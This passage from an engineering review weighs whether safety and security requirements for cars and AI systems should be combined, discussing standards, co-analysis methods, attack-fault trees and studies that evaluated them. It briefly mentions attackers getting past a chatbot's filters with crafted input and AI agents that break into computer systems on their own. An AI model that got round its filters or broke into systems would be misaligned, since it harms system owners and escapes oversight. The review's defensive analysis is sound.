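*From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2025) uses an example based on car brakes to study conflicts between safety and security requirements. It starts from hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which covers safety, and threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which covers security. Teams often carry these out separately, so the resulting requirements may conflict. For example, a security feature may compromise a safety requirement, or a set of requirements may be impossible to satisfy together.

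These two problems need different remedies. In the time budget above, authentication causes a missed deadline, but engineers can meet both requirements by changing the network priorities. No design can unlock the doors after every blow to the bumper and also keep them locked when a thief hits the bumper with a hammer, so someone has to rewrite one of those requirements.

Arnaboldi and colleagues use a minimal logical model to classify several kinds of interaction, and they consider whether a system still satisfies its requirements after it changes. A patch that lengthens an authentication code, for instance, could make the system miss a deadline that the original design met. Their classification generalises the "feature interaction" problem, of which the thief with the hammer is an example. They suggest that understanding these interactions can help engineers whenever they revise a design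 or its implementation, even if they don't use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its requirements.

The paper explores ideas through one example, so it doesn't show how often such clashes occur in real projects. There are signs that companies could easily miss them. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by Huber and colleagues, in which most of the European automotive organisations surveyed did not actively consider how safety and security requirements affect each other. *Secure by design through integrated security, safety and human factors* (2026) describes a similar problem in defence and critical infrastructure, where teams often make early decisions about authentication and safety interlocks in parallel, making it harder to see how one decision affects another.

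### Ways to resolve a conflict

The simplest way to resolve a conflict between safety and security is a priority rule, such as "after an impact, unlock the doors". The rule makes the car's behaviour predictable but leaves a weakness in whichever has lower priority, in this case security. Menon and Vidalis recommend adding another layer of protection to address that weakness. For example, a car that unlocks after every impact could also sound its alarm and refuse to start without the key.

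Engineers can also redesign the system to remove the conflict. Nhlabatsi and colleagues ask how crash protection can distinguish a real crash from a faked one. A designer might make it trigger only when the whole car suddenly decelerates and the bumper is hit. For patches, the designer might separate communication software from braking software, so that a change to one requires less retesting of the other. This works only if the company can show that the two don't interfere with each other.

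A third option is to separate the conflicting functions by time or mode. A car could install updates only when parked. Menon and Vidalis warn that isolating a system is not necessarily safe, so the car could isolate a compromised unit immediately when parked but come to a safe stop first when moving. Separation helps less with the doors, because switching off crash unlocking when the car is parked and empty would not protect a driver waiting at a junction.

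The company can accept any remaining risk. For example, it might decide that an occasional break-in with a hammer is less dangerous than people being trapped after a crash, and record its reasons.

### Who decides

In the method of Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, the development, safety and security teams agree on the goals, the risk levels and what to do about each risk. If protective measures conflict, the safety and security teams meet and make trade-offs that leave an acceptable residual risk. Ponsard, Massonet and Dallons tried a similar arrangement, with a connected car that brakes automatically as their example. Safety and security engineers worked with a system engineer on one model, then reviewed the proposed solutions in a second round.

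Joint review is sensible, but the safety and security teams may still disagree, and then someone with authority over both has to choose. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite a review in which 49 of 68 methods for coordinating safety and security do not address how to resolve such conflicts.

The people who find a conflict may also lack the power to resolve it. Company X can't raise the priority of brake requests by itself, because the network belongs to the carmaker. Dstl's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), from the UK's defence research laboratory, describes a similar case in which a supplier wrote requirements for a small software plug-in that tracks drone deliveries. Many of the requirements concerned the wider system, including one for the drone to detect false GPS signals. Dstl recommends a procedure for escalating such requirements to whoever can act on them. It also recommends that teams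 make requirements traceable to the analysis behind them and specify what expertise the work needs.

Menon and Vidalis explain that companies in the UK must reduce safety risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", but can decide for themselves how much security risk to accept, within the limits of legislation. A carmaker therefore has some freedom to decide how much to spend on protecting stored camera recordings, but less freedom with forged brake requests, which can injure people and so also fall under the stricter safety rule.

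## How car engineering coordinates safety and security work

A carmaker's safety engineers and security engineers are both concerned with the message that activates the brakes, so at some point they have to coordinate. The car standards require them to communicate but leave most practical questions open, such as when to meet, which documents to compare and what to do if they disagree. Researchers have proposed timetables for the whole project and methods for analysing faults and attacks together.

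### What the standards require

The second edition of ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctions, requires a company to maintain effective communication channels between functional safety, cybersecurity and other disciplines that affect safety. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, similarly requires the company to identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity and keep in contact with them, so that it can decide how cybersecurity fits into existing processes and exchange relevant information.

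A company could arguably meet both duties by holding a regular meeting. An annex to ISO 26262 gives fuller advice on how the two disciplines might interact. Bramberger, Martin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Co-engineering of Safety and Security Life Cycles for Engineering of Automotive Systems* that the annex is only informative, so companies may ignore it. They concluded that no standard gave a structured process for co-engineering. ISO/SAE 21434 was still under development at the time, but Skoglund, Warg and colleagues worked from its final draft in *Synchronisation of an Automotive Multi-Concern Development Process* and also found little guidance on turning the duty to cooperate into a practical process.

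| Provision | Status |
|---|---|
| Channels between functional safety and cybersecurity (ISO 26262) | Mandatory |
| Channels between cybersecurity and related disciplines (ISO/SAE 21434) | Mandatory |
| Use of the ISO 26262 severity scale to rate a threat's safety impact (ISO/SAE 21434) | Mandatory |
| Advice on how the two disciplines might interact (annex to ISO 26262) | Informative |
| A structured process for doing the work together | In neither standard |

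The severity scale is the only technical content in this table that one team must take from the other.

### A timetable for three standards

Skoglund's team drew a single chart covering ISO 26262, ISO 21448 (hazards that arise without a fault) and ISO/SAE 21434. The chart follows the V-model, a common way to diagram engineering projects. Engineers refine a general idea into detailed designs down the left side of the V, then test each level of the design up the right side, from single components to the whole car.

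At eight points along the V, the teams stop and compare one document from each standard. Four of these points come during design:

| Stage | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 | What the teams align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Item definition | Functional description | Item definition | Where and with whom the car will operate |
| Risk analysis | Hazard analysis report | Validation target | Cybersecurity goals | Assumptions about exposure, likelihood and consequences |
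| Architecture | Functional safety concept | Considerations on design and architecture | Cybersecurity concept | Fallback behaviour, fault tolerance and validation criteria |
| System design | Technical safety concept | Analysis of triggering events | Refined cybersecurity specification | The same matters in technical detail |

The other four points come during testing, when the teams compare their test plans. They don't compare test reports, because they return to the design stage anyway if any results are inconsistent.

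Suppose SMIRK's camera images become unreadable. The safety concept might require the car to keep braking for obstacles using radar alone, in case the camera has failed, while the security concept might require SMIRK to shut down, in case someone has tampered with the images. Both responses are defensible, but the car can only do one. If the teams compare their concepts at the architecture stage, they will notice the conflict before anyone writes the software.

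Skoglund and colleagues consider eight points the minimum for aligning the work effectively, but they say they can't tell whether eight are enough without a thorough evaluation, which they outline. It would compare the loose coordination that the standards require, the eight-point timetable, and a seamless process that makes no distinction between safety and security. The researchers would measure throughput and the total effort in design and verification. The experiment would be useful to anyone who wants to combine the two disciplines, though it would also need to count the hazards each process missed.

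*In Search of Synergies in a Multi-Concern Development Lifecycle* (Skoglund, Warg and Sangchoolie, 2018), an earlier study by two members of the same team and another colleague, compared separate and coordinated development of a satellite positioning unit for a motorway autopilot. Coordination saved no labour during design. Its main benefit was completeness, because engineers who consider safety and security together are less likely to miss a dependency between them. Encryption was the only protective measure that served both purposes, since it keeps data secret and guards against accidental corruption.

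Testing offered much larger savings. Both teams can use the same simulators and test vehicles, and most of the tests in both standards check general product quality. These findings come mostly from modelling the two processes, using an early draft of ISO/SAE 21434, and not from timing real teams. The proposed "Safety and Security" heading in a questionnaire may well make people's analysis more complete, but the findings give little reason to expect it to save them design work.

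### The source behind the 2021 recommendation

Borg and colleagues wrote in 2021 that car engineering recommends co-engineering, citing only a 2017 conference paper by Amorim and colleagues. That paper links safety and security patterns, which are reusable solutions to common design problems, and guides engineers in choosing and combining them. *A fusion safety and security analysis framework for intelligent and connected vehicles* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach as a repeated process in which engineers update the safety analysis as new requirements arrive, until the design meets both safety and security requirements.

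For SMIRK, the first pattern might be a second, independent check on every brake request. An attacker could forge the messages the checking unit receives, so the team adds a security pattern, message authentication. Authentication takes time, so the safety engineers must check again whether the brake request meets its deadline. If it arrives too late, they change the design and repeat the process.

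This is a sensible way to work, and Amorim's team demonstrated it on an automotive example. But the paper proposes a method and does not survey what carmakers do, so it is rather weak evidence of what the industry recommends. The communication duty in ISO 26262 would have been a stronger citation. In either case, the recommendation is for a shared process, not a shared requirement text.

### Safety methods with attackers added

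Several combined methods take an established safety analysis and add attackers to it.

Engineers use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) to derive safety goals from malfunctions. **SAHARA**, or security-aware HARA (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015), combines HARA with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorized rights).

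The team looks for threats to each function of the system. It rates each threat by how critical it is and by the resources and know-how an attacker would need. These ratings determine a security level, which helps the team decide how many countermeasures to consider. If a threat could violate a safety goal, the team passes it on to the safety analysis. For example, jamming SMIRK's radar is a denial-of-service attack, but the safety engineers would also have to address it because the car may fail to brake for a pedestrian.

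**FMVEA** extends failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail. The added V stands for vulnerabilities. The team needs a diagram of the physical components. For each component it lists failure modes and "threat modes", which are ways an attacker could defeat its security, and then records the causes, the effects and a risk estimate. For SMIRK, part of the table might look like this, before the team adds the risk estimates:

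| Component | Mode | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Failure: reports an object that is not there | Echo from a sign gantry | Ghost braking, if the network also errs |
| Radar | Threat: reports nothing | Jamming | No braking for a pedestrian |
| Link to the brakes | Failure: carries a corrupted request | Memory fault | Ghost braking |
| Link to the brakes | Threat: carries a forged request | No authentication | Ghost braking |

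The table groups faults and attacks that have the same effect, but its part-by-part structure is a weakness. Cioroaica, Kar and Sorokos write in *Comparison of Safety and Security analysis techniques* that the method can list many vulnerabilities in single components and still miss critical threats to the whole system.

**CHASSIS** (combined harm assessment of safety and security for information systems) focuses on how people and components interact. The team begins with use cases, which describe what users do with the system, and diagrams of the messages passed between components. Safety, security and domain experts then brainstorm about what could go wrong, using guide words from the HAZOP method. They draw the results as misuse cases and failure sequences, then use these to write safety and security requirements. CHASSIS does not rank the risks, so the team needs another way to decide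 which requirements matter most.

### Commands that become dangerous

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that the team wants to prevent. The team draws the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, and then asks when each command would be dangerous. A command can be missing when the system needs it, given when it should not be (as in ghost braking), badly timed, or the wrong length. Finally, the team looks for scenarios that could produce the dangerous command.

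Young and Leveson's STPA-Sec extends STPA to include hostile scenarios. They assume a determined attacker will probably get in somewhere, so they aim to keep critical functions working despite the intrusion.

In *Safety and Security Co-Engineering and Argumentation Framework*, Martin, Bramberger and colleagues applied STPA-Sec to the battery system of a hybrid car. One dangerous command was a request to overcharge the battery, which could set it on fire. A defective temperature sensor could cause this request, and so could someone tampering with the link to the charging unit. The team also considered that a car owner who leases the battery might hack the software to charge faster, having little reason to protect the battery's lifespan.

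Martin's team argues that a safety analysis limited to faults would miss this scenario, while a separate security analysis would not show why it matters for safety. This is a good argument for a shared analysis, although a thorough security team might well have considered the owner too. *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016), which also used a hybrid car's battery system, reports several limitations of the STPA-Sec security extension.

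*Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, the 2024 study that supplied the Wi-Fi attack in the earlier example, adds detail to STPA with a "loss scenario tree". The tree starts with a dangerous command and branches into the components that could produce it, then the kinds of attack or fault that could affect each component, and finally the steps by which each would happen. For unneeded braking, one branch leads to the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. An attacker can detect these pulses and send back false ones, so that the car detects an obstacle that isn't there.

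Li and colleagues also used the method to compare four security requirements with three requirements to reduce delays, and found a conflict in six of the twelve pairs. It is helpful to know this before choosing the hardware.

Their method uses an ordinary HARA for scenarios with only accidental causes and applies the single risk matrix only to scenarios that involve an attack. This makes it less likely that a new hacking tool will change the requirements for purely accidental faults. But the method ultimately assigns an ASIL to a whole component, such as the brake control module, so the company would still have to record which causes the rating covers.

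### An attack-fault tree for ghost braking

A fault tree starts with an accident and works down through the faults that could cause it. An attack tree does the same for an attacker's goal. An attack-fault tree includes both faults and attacks and connects them with gates. Under an OR gate, any one event is enough to cause the event above, while an AND gate requires all of them.

Here is a small tree for SMIRK. The figures are invented, and the rates are per million hours of motorway driving.

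- **The car brakes at full force with nobody ahead (OR)**
  - A memory fault triggers a brake request: 0.05
  - The sensors call for braking (AND)
    - The radar raises a false alarm (OR)
      - A sign gantry returns an echo: 1,000
      - An attacker fakes an echo: 0.1
    - The network mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the image: 1 in 10,000 false alarms
  - A forged request reaches the brakes (AND)
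    - An intruder sends a request over the internal network: 1
    - The brake controller accepts it: every time without authentication, 1 time in 100 with it

The rates multiply at an AND gate and, for rare events like these, simply add up at an OR gate. Engineers can then list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident:

| Minimal cut set | Without authentication | With authentication |
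|---|---|---|
| Memory fault | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gantry echo and network error | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Faked echo and network error | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Intrusion and accepted request | 1 | 0.01 |
| **Total** | **1.15** | **0.16** |

Authentication reduces the total by about 86%. The gantry echo is then the largest remaining cause, and it involves neither a fault nor an attacker, so Company X should probably work on perception next. Separate safety and security analyses could each have found some of the causes, but neither would have ranked them all together.

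The faked echo combines an attack with an ordinary mistake by the network. A safety team might leave it out because it involves an attacker, and a security team might leave it out because they assume the network works. The negligible rate in the table is misleading because the multiplication treats the two events as independent, and an attacker can cause both. Someone who fakes an echo might also hold up a life-size picture of a pedestrian. If the picture fools the network half the time, the rate rises 5,000-fold, from 0.00001 to 0.05.

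The attack rates are also much less certain than the others. Engineers can estimate how often false echoes occur from test drives, but they have no comparable data on future intrusions. The cut sets are therefore more trustworthy than the totals, because they show which combinations lead to an accident even if nobody knows how often an attacker will try.

In *Semi-automatic Integrated Safety and Security Analysis for Automotive Systems*, Fockel, Schubert and colleagues describe software they built to generate such trees without the probabilities. A systems engineer first models the car's components and the messages between them. A safety engineer marks hazards on the model, and a security engineer marks threats. The software then computes how failures and attacks spread between components and lists the minimal cut sets.

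One example applies the method to a system that drives the car on motorways and must hand control back to the driver before an exit. The system locates itself by GPS and by matching what its sensors detect to a map. Because the software compares the two positions, an attacker who falsifies the GPS data can cause a crash only if a sensor error occurs at the same time. The safety engineers' comparison therefore also protects against this attack. But an attacker who blocks the map data can cause a crash without any other fault.

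The software leaves out threats that only disclose information or let someone deny having done something, because these do not directly endanger anyone. That is reasonable for a safety tool, but Company X would still need a separate analysis of threats such as stolen camera recordings.

### How researchers have tested the methods

Fockel and colleagues tested their software on two versions of the motorway system. The smaller model, with 9 components, produced 83 critical paths and 6 minimal cut sets. The larger, with 19 components, produced 171 paths and 12 cut sets. The whole run took under four seconds. Domain experts judged the results correct and complete, but the study did not compare them with what two separate teams would have found. The researchers acknowledge that they may have been biased because they designed and conducted the case study themselves, although another researcher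 wrote the prototype.

Many evaluations in this field are weakened by the fact that the evaluators had devised at least one of the methods under test. Macher's team demonstrated its SAHARA method on automotive systems. Schmittner's team, which had developed FMVEA, compared it with CHASSIS on a car system in 2015. Li's team tested its method on emergency braking and compared it with four others in a table of features, such as whether each includes the human driver, rather than by the number of hazards each found. Sun's team used adaptive cruise control to illustrate its own framework. These car studies show that the methods are workable, but provide little evidence on whether they are better than separate analyses.

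Cioroaica's team is more independent. It applied four methods that other researchers had devised to a platoon, a group of vehicles that drive close together and exchange data by radio. Its ratings include these:

| | FMVEA | SAHARA | CHASSIS | STPA-Sec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of analysis | Bottom-up | Bottom-up | Bottom-up | Top-down |
| Rates risks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Needs domain expertise | No | No | Yes | Yes |
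| Repeatability of results | High | High | Low | Low |
| Effort | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

There seems to be a trade-off between repeatability and openness. Methods with fixed tables are easier to repeat, while the more open ones depend on who takes part. But Cioroaica and colleagues based the repeatability ratings on their own judgement and did not test them by having several teams repeat the analyses. They also thought SAHARA rates risks well but gives analysts no clear direction on how to find them.

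Some of the more informative comparisons come from ships and boats. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared three methods on the same vessel. According to Cioroaica's summary, STPA-Sec took almost twice as much effort as FMVEA, and CHASSIS took about 50% more. A later boat study, *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen), found more safety risks when the security analysis was done before the safety analysis than after it. If this also holds for cars, many car companies may be working in the less productive order, since safety is the older and better established discipline in their industry.

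*A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* (Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) came closer to a controlled comparison. Two independent teams analysed the same conceptual autonomous ship, each using a different method that combined safety and security analysis. This is a good design, but with only one team per method, it is hard to separate the quality of the method from the skill of the team. Because both methods were combined ones, the study also can't show whether combining safety and security analysis was worthwhile.

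None of these studies compared joint and separate safety and security analysis by having similarly skilled teams analyse the same car. The 2018 positioning study addressed this comparison, but mainly by modelling the two processes.

There is even less evidence for machine learning. TIGARS, a research project on assuring self-driving vehicles, analysed how security affects safety in a research vehicle with machine-learning components, in guidance hosted by the University of York. It found credible threats to those components if an attacker could alter their inputs or outputs, and suggested additional alarms and monitoring. The researchers caution that a more mature vehicle might have given different results.

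### What car engineers combine in practice

Of the four meanings of "combined", car practice most supports a shared process, because the main standards require safety and security teams to communicate. In practice, however, Fockel and colleagues write that these teams still work separately, which fits Huber's 2018 survey of European automotive organisations.

Safety and security teams do not have to share an analysis, and the methods for combining the two do not seem to be standard tools. The *TRS Yellow Volume* (2025), a guide to risk analysis from the German car industry association (VDA), lists FMEA, fault trees and HARA in its catalogue of methods, but not the combined methods FMVEA and CHASSIS. The catalogue also includes a method for analysing trade-offs in a system's architecture, which could help teams settle conflicts whether or not they did the analysis together.

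Shared requirement texts have less support. Engineers tend to write separate safety and security requirements and link them. In the 2018 positioning study, the safety goal was that the autopilot "may only be activated on certified roads", and it had the highest rating, ASIL D. The cybersecurity goal was to protect the integrity of the data to fulfil that safety goal, which it quoted word for word. Anyone who changes the safety goal can therefore see that the security goal may need to change too, but each goal keeps its own rating and standard. An assessment list could use similar cross-references without putting safety and security under one heading.

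Car engineering also offers little support for a single verdict on safety and security. In the process that Bramberger and colleagues propose, even a joint analysis produces two results, an ASIL and a security risk level, and each helps determine which activities the project must include. Martin and colleagues do combine the two in a single argument that the car is acceptably safe and secure, called a safety and security case. But the case is complete only when every assurance activity has succeeded, so good results on braking distance can't make up for a failed test of the brake controller's authentication.

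Sun's framework comes closest to a single score. It covers functional safety, hazards that arise without a fault, and cybersecurity, and produces one "fusion" risk value. At an early stage, the team makes a table of possible failures and unsafe manoeuvres, entering a 1 where a failure leads directly to a manoeuvre and a 0 elsewhere. The functional safety score is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the number of 1s. A system with four 1s scores 2 and one with nine scores 3, regardless of how serious the failures or manoeuvres are. Splitting one failure into two more detailed ones can raise the score without any change to the car.

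Sun and colleagues use these early scores to decide what to analyse first, and bring in severity, exposure and controllability later. They also calculate how much each factor contributes to the final value, so that engineers can find the weak points. A regulator who saw only the total could not tell whether Company X needed a better pedestrian detector or better network security.

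## Arguments for and against a single combined requirement

Carmakers tend to write separate safety and security requirements, but that does not settle how to write them for AI. Researchers have argued both for combining the two and for keeping them apart. Many of their arguments are about sharing an analysis, process or verdict, so they have little bearing on whether to write a single requirement.

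### "If it's not secure, it's not safe"

The best-known argument for combining is the subtitle of a paper by Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*: "If it's not secure, it's not safe". The slogan also appears in official British guidance, NPSA's *Security-informed safety*, from the National Protective Security Authority. Applied to SMIRK, the argument is:

1. The safety case assumes that the brake controller receives only genuine requests.
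2. An attacker who can forge a request makes that assumption false.
3. Company X therefore can't show that the car is safe without evidence that outsiders can't forge requests.

The second premise is realistic. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety* describes how falsified data could make a self-driving research vehicle apply its emergency brake in the middle of a junction.

Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed, claim by claim, an outline safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. The hazards stayed the same, but the team had to reconsider how likely each was to cause an accident, since someone might be trying to cause one. They also added claims about malicious events after the device enters service and about leaks of information that could help an attacker. They concluded that a significant portion of the safety case would have to address security explicitly.

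The slogan that an insecure system is unsafe is too strong if taken literally. Stealing a car's camera recordings, for example, does not affect its brakes. Bloomfield and colleagues allow for this by splitting the claim "system is safe and secure" into issues of security only, safety only, and both, and the slogan is true only of the last group.

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for clearer Chinese terminology, explains that a security issue may defeat a safety argument without being a safety issue. Similarly, the safety case for a bridge may depend on a flood forecast, but this doesn't make forecasting part of structural engineering. This dependence is a good reason for safety engineers to obtain security evidence, which takes a shared process and perhaps a shared analysis. It doesn't require a combined requirement, since a cross-reference between separate ones would be enough.

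### Earlier discovery of conflicts and less duplicated work

*Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) gives one business reason for integrating safety and security: conflicts between them can delay a project and force engineers to redo much of the design, so it is better to find them early. For example, many rail and power-plant systems shut down when something goes wrong, which protects people but makes it fairly easy for an attacker to stop the service. A security engineer who saw such a design early could ask for a way to recover quickly.

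Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Assuring Safety and Security* (University of York, 2020), describes how long a problem can last if people discover it late. The Aurora test of 2007 showed that a cyber-attack could destroy physical equipment in the power industry by exploiting a measure that engineers had installed for safety. Six years later, only two suppliers of protective relays offered a device to prevent the attack.

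This is an argument for a shared process, because the teams have to talk while they can still change the design. A shared text would help only if people read it at that stage. A company that filled in the ALTAI questionnaire just before releasing its product would discover conflicts late, however the questionnaire's headings were arranged.

The other business reason is cost, since customers "do not want to pay twice for assurance". Netkachova and Bloomfield mention automated code analysis as useful for both safety and security. There is also a precedent for a joint text in SafSec, which Johnson describes as a standard for certifying the safety and security of complex systems together. It aims to reduce cost and effort by managing all the risks in one process, but reviewers found that it gave little help with trade-offs and needed more guidance on the cultural and economic difficulties of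 combining the two.

Even without a combined requirement, a company can avoid much of the duplicated work by submitting the same test report for both the safety and the security requirements. It still has to check that the report meets both.

### The same injury from different causes

A pedestrian hit by a car suffers the same injury whether the radar failed or someone jammed it. If requirements exist to protect people, they should arguably cover the injury whatever its cause. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker can defeat a system's security and make it behave abnormally, causing the harm that safety work is meant to prevent.

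This is probably the best argument for a shared text, because it concerns the requirement's purpose and not just the way people work. It supports a common goal, such as "the car must not brake at full force unless a collision is imminent." Engineers still need separate requirements under that goal for forged requests and false radar echoes.

However, the argument covers only security failures that can injure someone. A requirement based on it would be a safety requirement that includes some security measures, and the theft of camera recordings would need a separate requirement.

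The cause may also matter to an injured person seeking compensation. Under US law, according to Qi and colleagues, a court could hold a company liable if it releases an AI model without any safeguards and the model causes harm. If the company followed best practice but users deliberately bypassed the safeguards, the users' actions might break the legal link between the company and the harm.

### Accidents have frequencies, but attackers adapt

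Qi and colleagues also explain why it is hard to put accidents and attacks on one scale. With enough data, engineers can estimate fairly well how often accidental failures will occur. But a failure that happens by accident one time in a million might happen every time for an attacker who controls the conditions. Attackers also change their methods, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future attacks.

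Machine-learning researchers tend to pursue different mathematical goals for safety and security. Both goals involve the loss, a number that measures how bad a model's error is. To reduce accidents, researchers typically choose the model with the lowest average loss over the inputs they expect. To resist attacks, they choose the model that minimizes the highest loss an attacker can cause.

These goals can favour different models. Qi and colleagues note that training a model to resist attacks often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose Company X has to choose between two pedestrian detectors, with these invented results:

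| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed in ordinary clothes | 5% | 7% |
| Pedestrians missed in a pattern designed to hide them | 90% | 30% |

Detector A misses fewer pedestrians than Detector B in ordinary use but more under attack. To combine each detector's results into one score, Company X would have to assume what share of pedestrians wear the pattern. Detector A misses fewer people overall only if that share is below about 3.2%, and no one can estimate the share reliably from past data.

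This is a strong argument against a shared verdict, but a shared text could set two limits. It might allow a detector to miss at most 7% of pedestrians in ordinary clothes and at most 40% of those wearing the pattern. Detector B would meet both limits, while Detector A would fail the second.

The contrast between averages and worst cases is also less sharp in practice. Safety engineers plan for the worst case when they calculate whether a brake request will arrive in time, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that statistics don't capture some rare accidents either.

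### A checksum and a keyed code

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference between safety and security with an example. Alice sends Bob a message over a line where random noise may corrupt it. She adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message by a public rule. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his result differs from the checksum, he knows something has changed.

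A checksum doesn't stop Eve, who intercepts the message and writes a different one. She knows how the checksum is calculated, so she calculates a new one for her version, and Bob's check succeeds. To detect the forgery, Alice and Bob need a message authentication code, which Eve can't calculate without their secret key.

With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly scrambled message passes Bob's check about once in 4.3 billion times, but Eve's forgery passes every time. With a keyed code of the same length, Eve can only guess, and each guess has about the same chance of passing as a scrambled message. Company X might therefore have excellent evidence that noise can't corrupt its brake requests and still have no protection against forged ones.

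Lin and colleagues conclude that safety and security require different methods, research programmes and policies. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) similarly argues that security threat modelling is generally unsuited to measuring the hazards an AI system poses, although its results can contribute to a wider safety assessment.

Safety and security can benefit from a shared analysis. A keyed code, for example, detects random corruption as well as forgery, so a team that considered both from the start might need only one mechanism. Requirements that call for different methods can also belong to the same category. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are both safety standards, yet they require quite different methods.

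Lin and colleagues want clearly separate definitions of safety and security, but they also recommend a unified risk management framework, with teams that include both safety engineers and security experts. Separate definitions are compatible with a shared process and even a shared heading. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, defines safety and security separately within one framework.

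### Sorting problems by intent

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety, which is about avoiding unintended harm, from AI security, which is about withstanding intentional attacks. A chatbot that gives false medical advice because of gaps in its training data has a safety problem, while an attacker getting past its filters with specially written input is a security problem.

Some cases are harder to sort. The table compares, for illustrative cases, the division by intent with the one Bloomfield and colleagues use, in which safety protects the surroundings from the system and security protects the system from its surroundings.

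| Case | By intent | By what needs protection |
|---|---|---|
| A memory fault makes the car brake | Safety | Safety |
| A forged request makes the car brake | Security | Both |
| A fashionable jacket happens to hide its wearer from the camera | Safety | Safety |
| Someone designs a jacket to hide its wearer | Security | Both |
| An owner switches off the safety cage because it keeps rejecting images | Unclear | Both |
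| A robber steps into the road to make the car stop | Security | Unclear, since the car works correctly |

The owner in this table switched off the safety cage deliberately but did not want to hurt anyone, which makes this careless misuse. Lin and colleagues describe security threats as the work of malicious actors and safety problems as arising from the system's own shortcomings, but neither description fits this case. If Company X sorted problems strictly by intent, its security team might dismiss this one because there was no attacker, and its safety team might dismiss it because someone had tampered with the car.

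Qi and colleagues acknowledge this grey area, citing people who give AI systems adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. AI agents that break into computer systems on their own are also hard to classify by intent.

The two jackets, one from a fashion company and one from an attacker, might produce the same camera image and the same error, so an engineer who finds a missed pedestrian in the records may be unable to tell which kind was responsible. The difference matters more after the repair, because an attacker might change the pattern in response to Company X retraining its network, while a fashion company won't. Intent is therefore more useful for deciding how strong a defence must be than for deciding which team should investigate a failure.

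Some researchers distinguish safety from security differently. Higham (2026), introducing a journal issue on AI for safety-critical systems, includes resistance to "malicious or inadvertent perturbations" under security. By that definition, the fashionable jacket could also be a security problem.

A joint heading has a modest advantage here because people can report the owner's tampering without first deciding whether it is a safety or a security matter. Separate headings could work almost as well if people were told to report doubtful cases under both.

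### Secret evidence and changing threats

One argument for keeping safety and security evidence in separate documents is that safety evidence is more convincing if outsiders can examine it, while security evidence may show attackers where a system is weak. Qi and colleagues give an example from nuclear power. When the United States considered sharing its expertise with other countries, safety technology was often easier to share, because information about security could expose weaknesses in American systems. Negotiators had to define the difference carefully because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*).

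Safety documents can also contain sensitive information. A fault tree for ghost braking lists the combinations of events that make a car stop suddenly, which a saboteur might find useful. A security certificate, however, can usually be public. Company X could use one heading and put sensitive details in a confidential annex. Secrecy is a bigger problem for a shared analysis, because adding attack paths to a safety analysis may limit who can read it.

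Another argument for separate requirements is that vulnerabilities could be fixed faster. Johnson notes that it can take years to correct a vulnerability in a safety-related system, partly because companies must recertify significant changes. If a single approval covered both safety and security, each new vulnerability could reopen the entire approval.

Security assessments can go out of date faster than safety assessments, which is a reason to avoid a single approval for both. A new vulnerability in a vehicle should sometimes reopen its safety approval, for instance if it lets someone forge brake requests. If it only exposes stored recordings, there is no need to repeat the braking tests. The difference in timing matters less for a single written requirement, which could set separate review dates for safety and security.

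### Losses that injure nobody

If a rival steals SMIRK's trained neural network, Company X loses money but nobody gets hurt. HARA rates only injuries, so a combined requirement that relied on it would leave out the theft. This seems a good reason to give security its own requirement.

One possible reply is to widen the meaning of safety. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) notes that AI researchers already use the word for a wide range of harms, although the paper itself uses the narrower engineering sense. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, ask whether safety engineers can realistically extend their work to intangible moral, social and economic harms. The University of York's *Understanding concept creep in safe AI* (2025) introduces a paper by Laura Fearnley on how advances in AI are broadening the concept of safety. A broader definition could include the theft, but engineers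 would still need a way to weigh lost revenue against a broken leg.

Johnson gives a better reply, using the example of an insulin pump that controls doses with machine learning. An attacker might copy the model by sending the pump many inputs and recording its responses. If the attacker did this by replaying old messages to a pump in use, the patient could receive too much insulin as a side effect of the theft.

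The value of a stolen model can't be measured on a scale of injuries, but engineers can't assume that the theft would injure no one until they know how the thief would carry it out. This supports analyzing safety and security together but rating their losses separately, as a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) already does for safety and financial impacts.

### The risk that one side crowds out the other

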